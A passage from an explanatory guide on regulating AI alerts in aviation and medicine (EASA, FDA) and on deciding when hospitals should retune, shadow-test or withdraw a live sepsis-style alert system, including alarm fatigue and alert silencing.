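**Aviation.** The Act's requirements apply to aviation through aviation law. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA intends to apply them first to the aviation domains named in Article 108 of the Act, and possibly to others later. In September 2026, EASA was still presenting both the specifications and Issue 03 of its concept paper as proposals. It told aviation regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The FAA rule on alerts in large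 aeroplanes applies whether or not an AI model produced the alert.

Under US law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says in its guidance that people making time-critical decisions lack the time for such a review. The 2022 version listed software that detects sepsis and alerts a professional as an example of a device. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy for some software that offers a single recommendation, but kept its position on time-critical decisions. A supplier therefore can't exempt an urgent sepsis warning from device regulation just by adding an explanation, because the nurse would not have time to review it.

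### When to retune or withdraw a live system

A team should set limits before launch, when nobody has a bad result to excuse. Suppose the hospital judges 91 alerts every month and expects 38% to be true. If fewer than 26 are true, the PPV has probably fallen, because chance alone would produce such a low number only about once in 40 months. Other signs need different responses:

| Sign | What to check first | Likely response |
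|---|---|---|
| PPV falls below the limit | Whether the danger has become rarer | Correct the scores and reset the threshold |
| Alerts double overnight | Sensors, measurement units and software updates | Switch off the affected alerts until engineers find the fault |
| More bad outcomes occur without an alert | Late data, or conditions new to the model | Restore the data, lower the threshold or retrain the model |
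| Responses to true and false alerts fall together | Alert load and staffing | Reduce the alerts or add staff |
| Staff usually act before the alert | Warning time compared with other monitoring | Warn earlier or remove the alert |
| Staff cover lights or disable alarms | Their reasons for doing so | Fix the problem they are avoiding |

The last sign is common. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe reports of controllers who covered a visual alarm with tape, and cite a study of an intensive care unit where staff had switched off almost 59% of alarms or changed their limits. Some of those changes may have suited individual patients, so the team should ask before reversing them.

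Hospitals should also review what happened to patients while the system was automatically silencing alerts, especially patients whose scores kept rising. Pennic reports that RWJBarnabas blocks a notification if the patient has had a rapid response or sepsis alert within the past six hours. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a model that updates every 20 minutes but sends no further pages about a patient for six hours after the first. In the Boston study of the Epic Sepsis Model, an eight-hour silence made the alerts barely better than chance.

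Retuning can help if the model still ranks dangerous cases above harmless ones. If no threshold keeps both the misses and the workload acceptable, the team should withdraw the system. The team should also withdraw it if the alerts work as intended but add nothing, as UC Davis Health did with its chest sensor. A single serious event can justify switching off a warning immediately, such as when operators followed a wrong instruction they would have rejected without the AI system's support.

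A retrained model, or a supplier's new version, should go back to shadow mode. The team can run it silently beside the old one and compare the two on the same cases. If the wording, timing or recommended action changes too, operators need another simulator trial.

Withdrawing the system has its own risks, because staff may have stopped doing the checks it replaced, and nurses who joined after the launch may never have learned them. Unless the system is causing harm, the hospital should retrain staff and restart the manual checks before switching it off. If the hospital has to switch it off immediately, the screens should show that it is unavailable, and managers should assign someone on each shift to do the checks.
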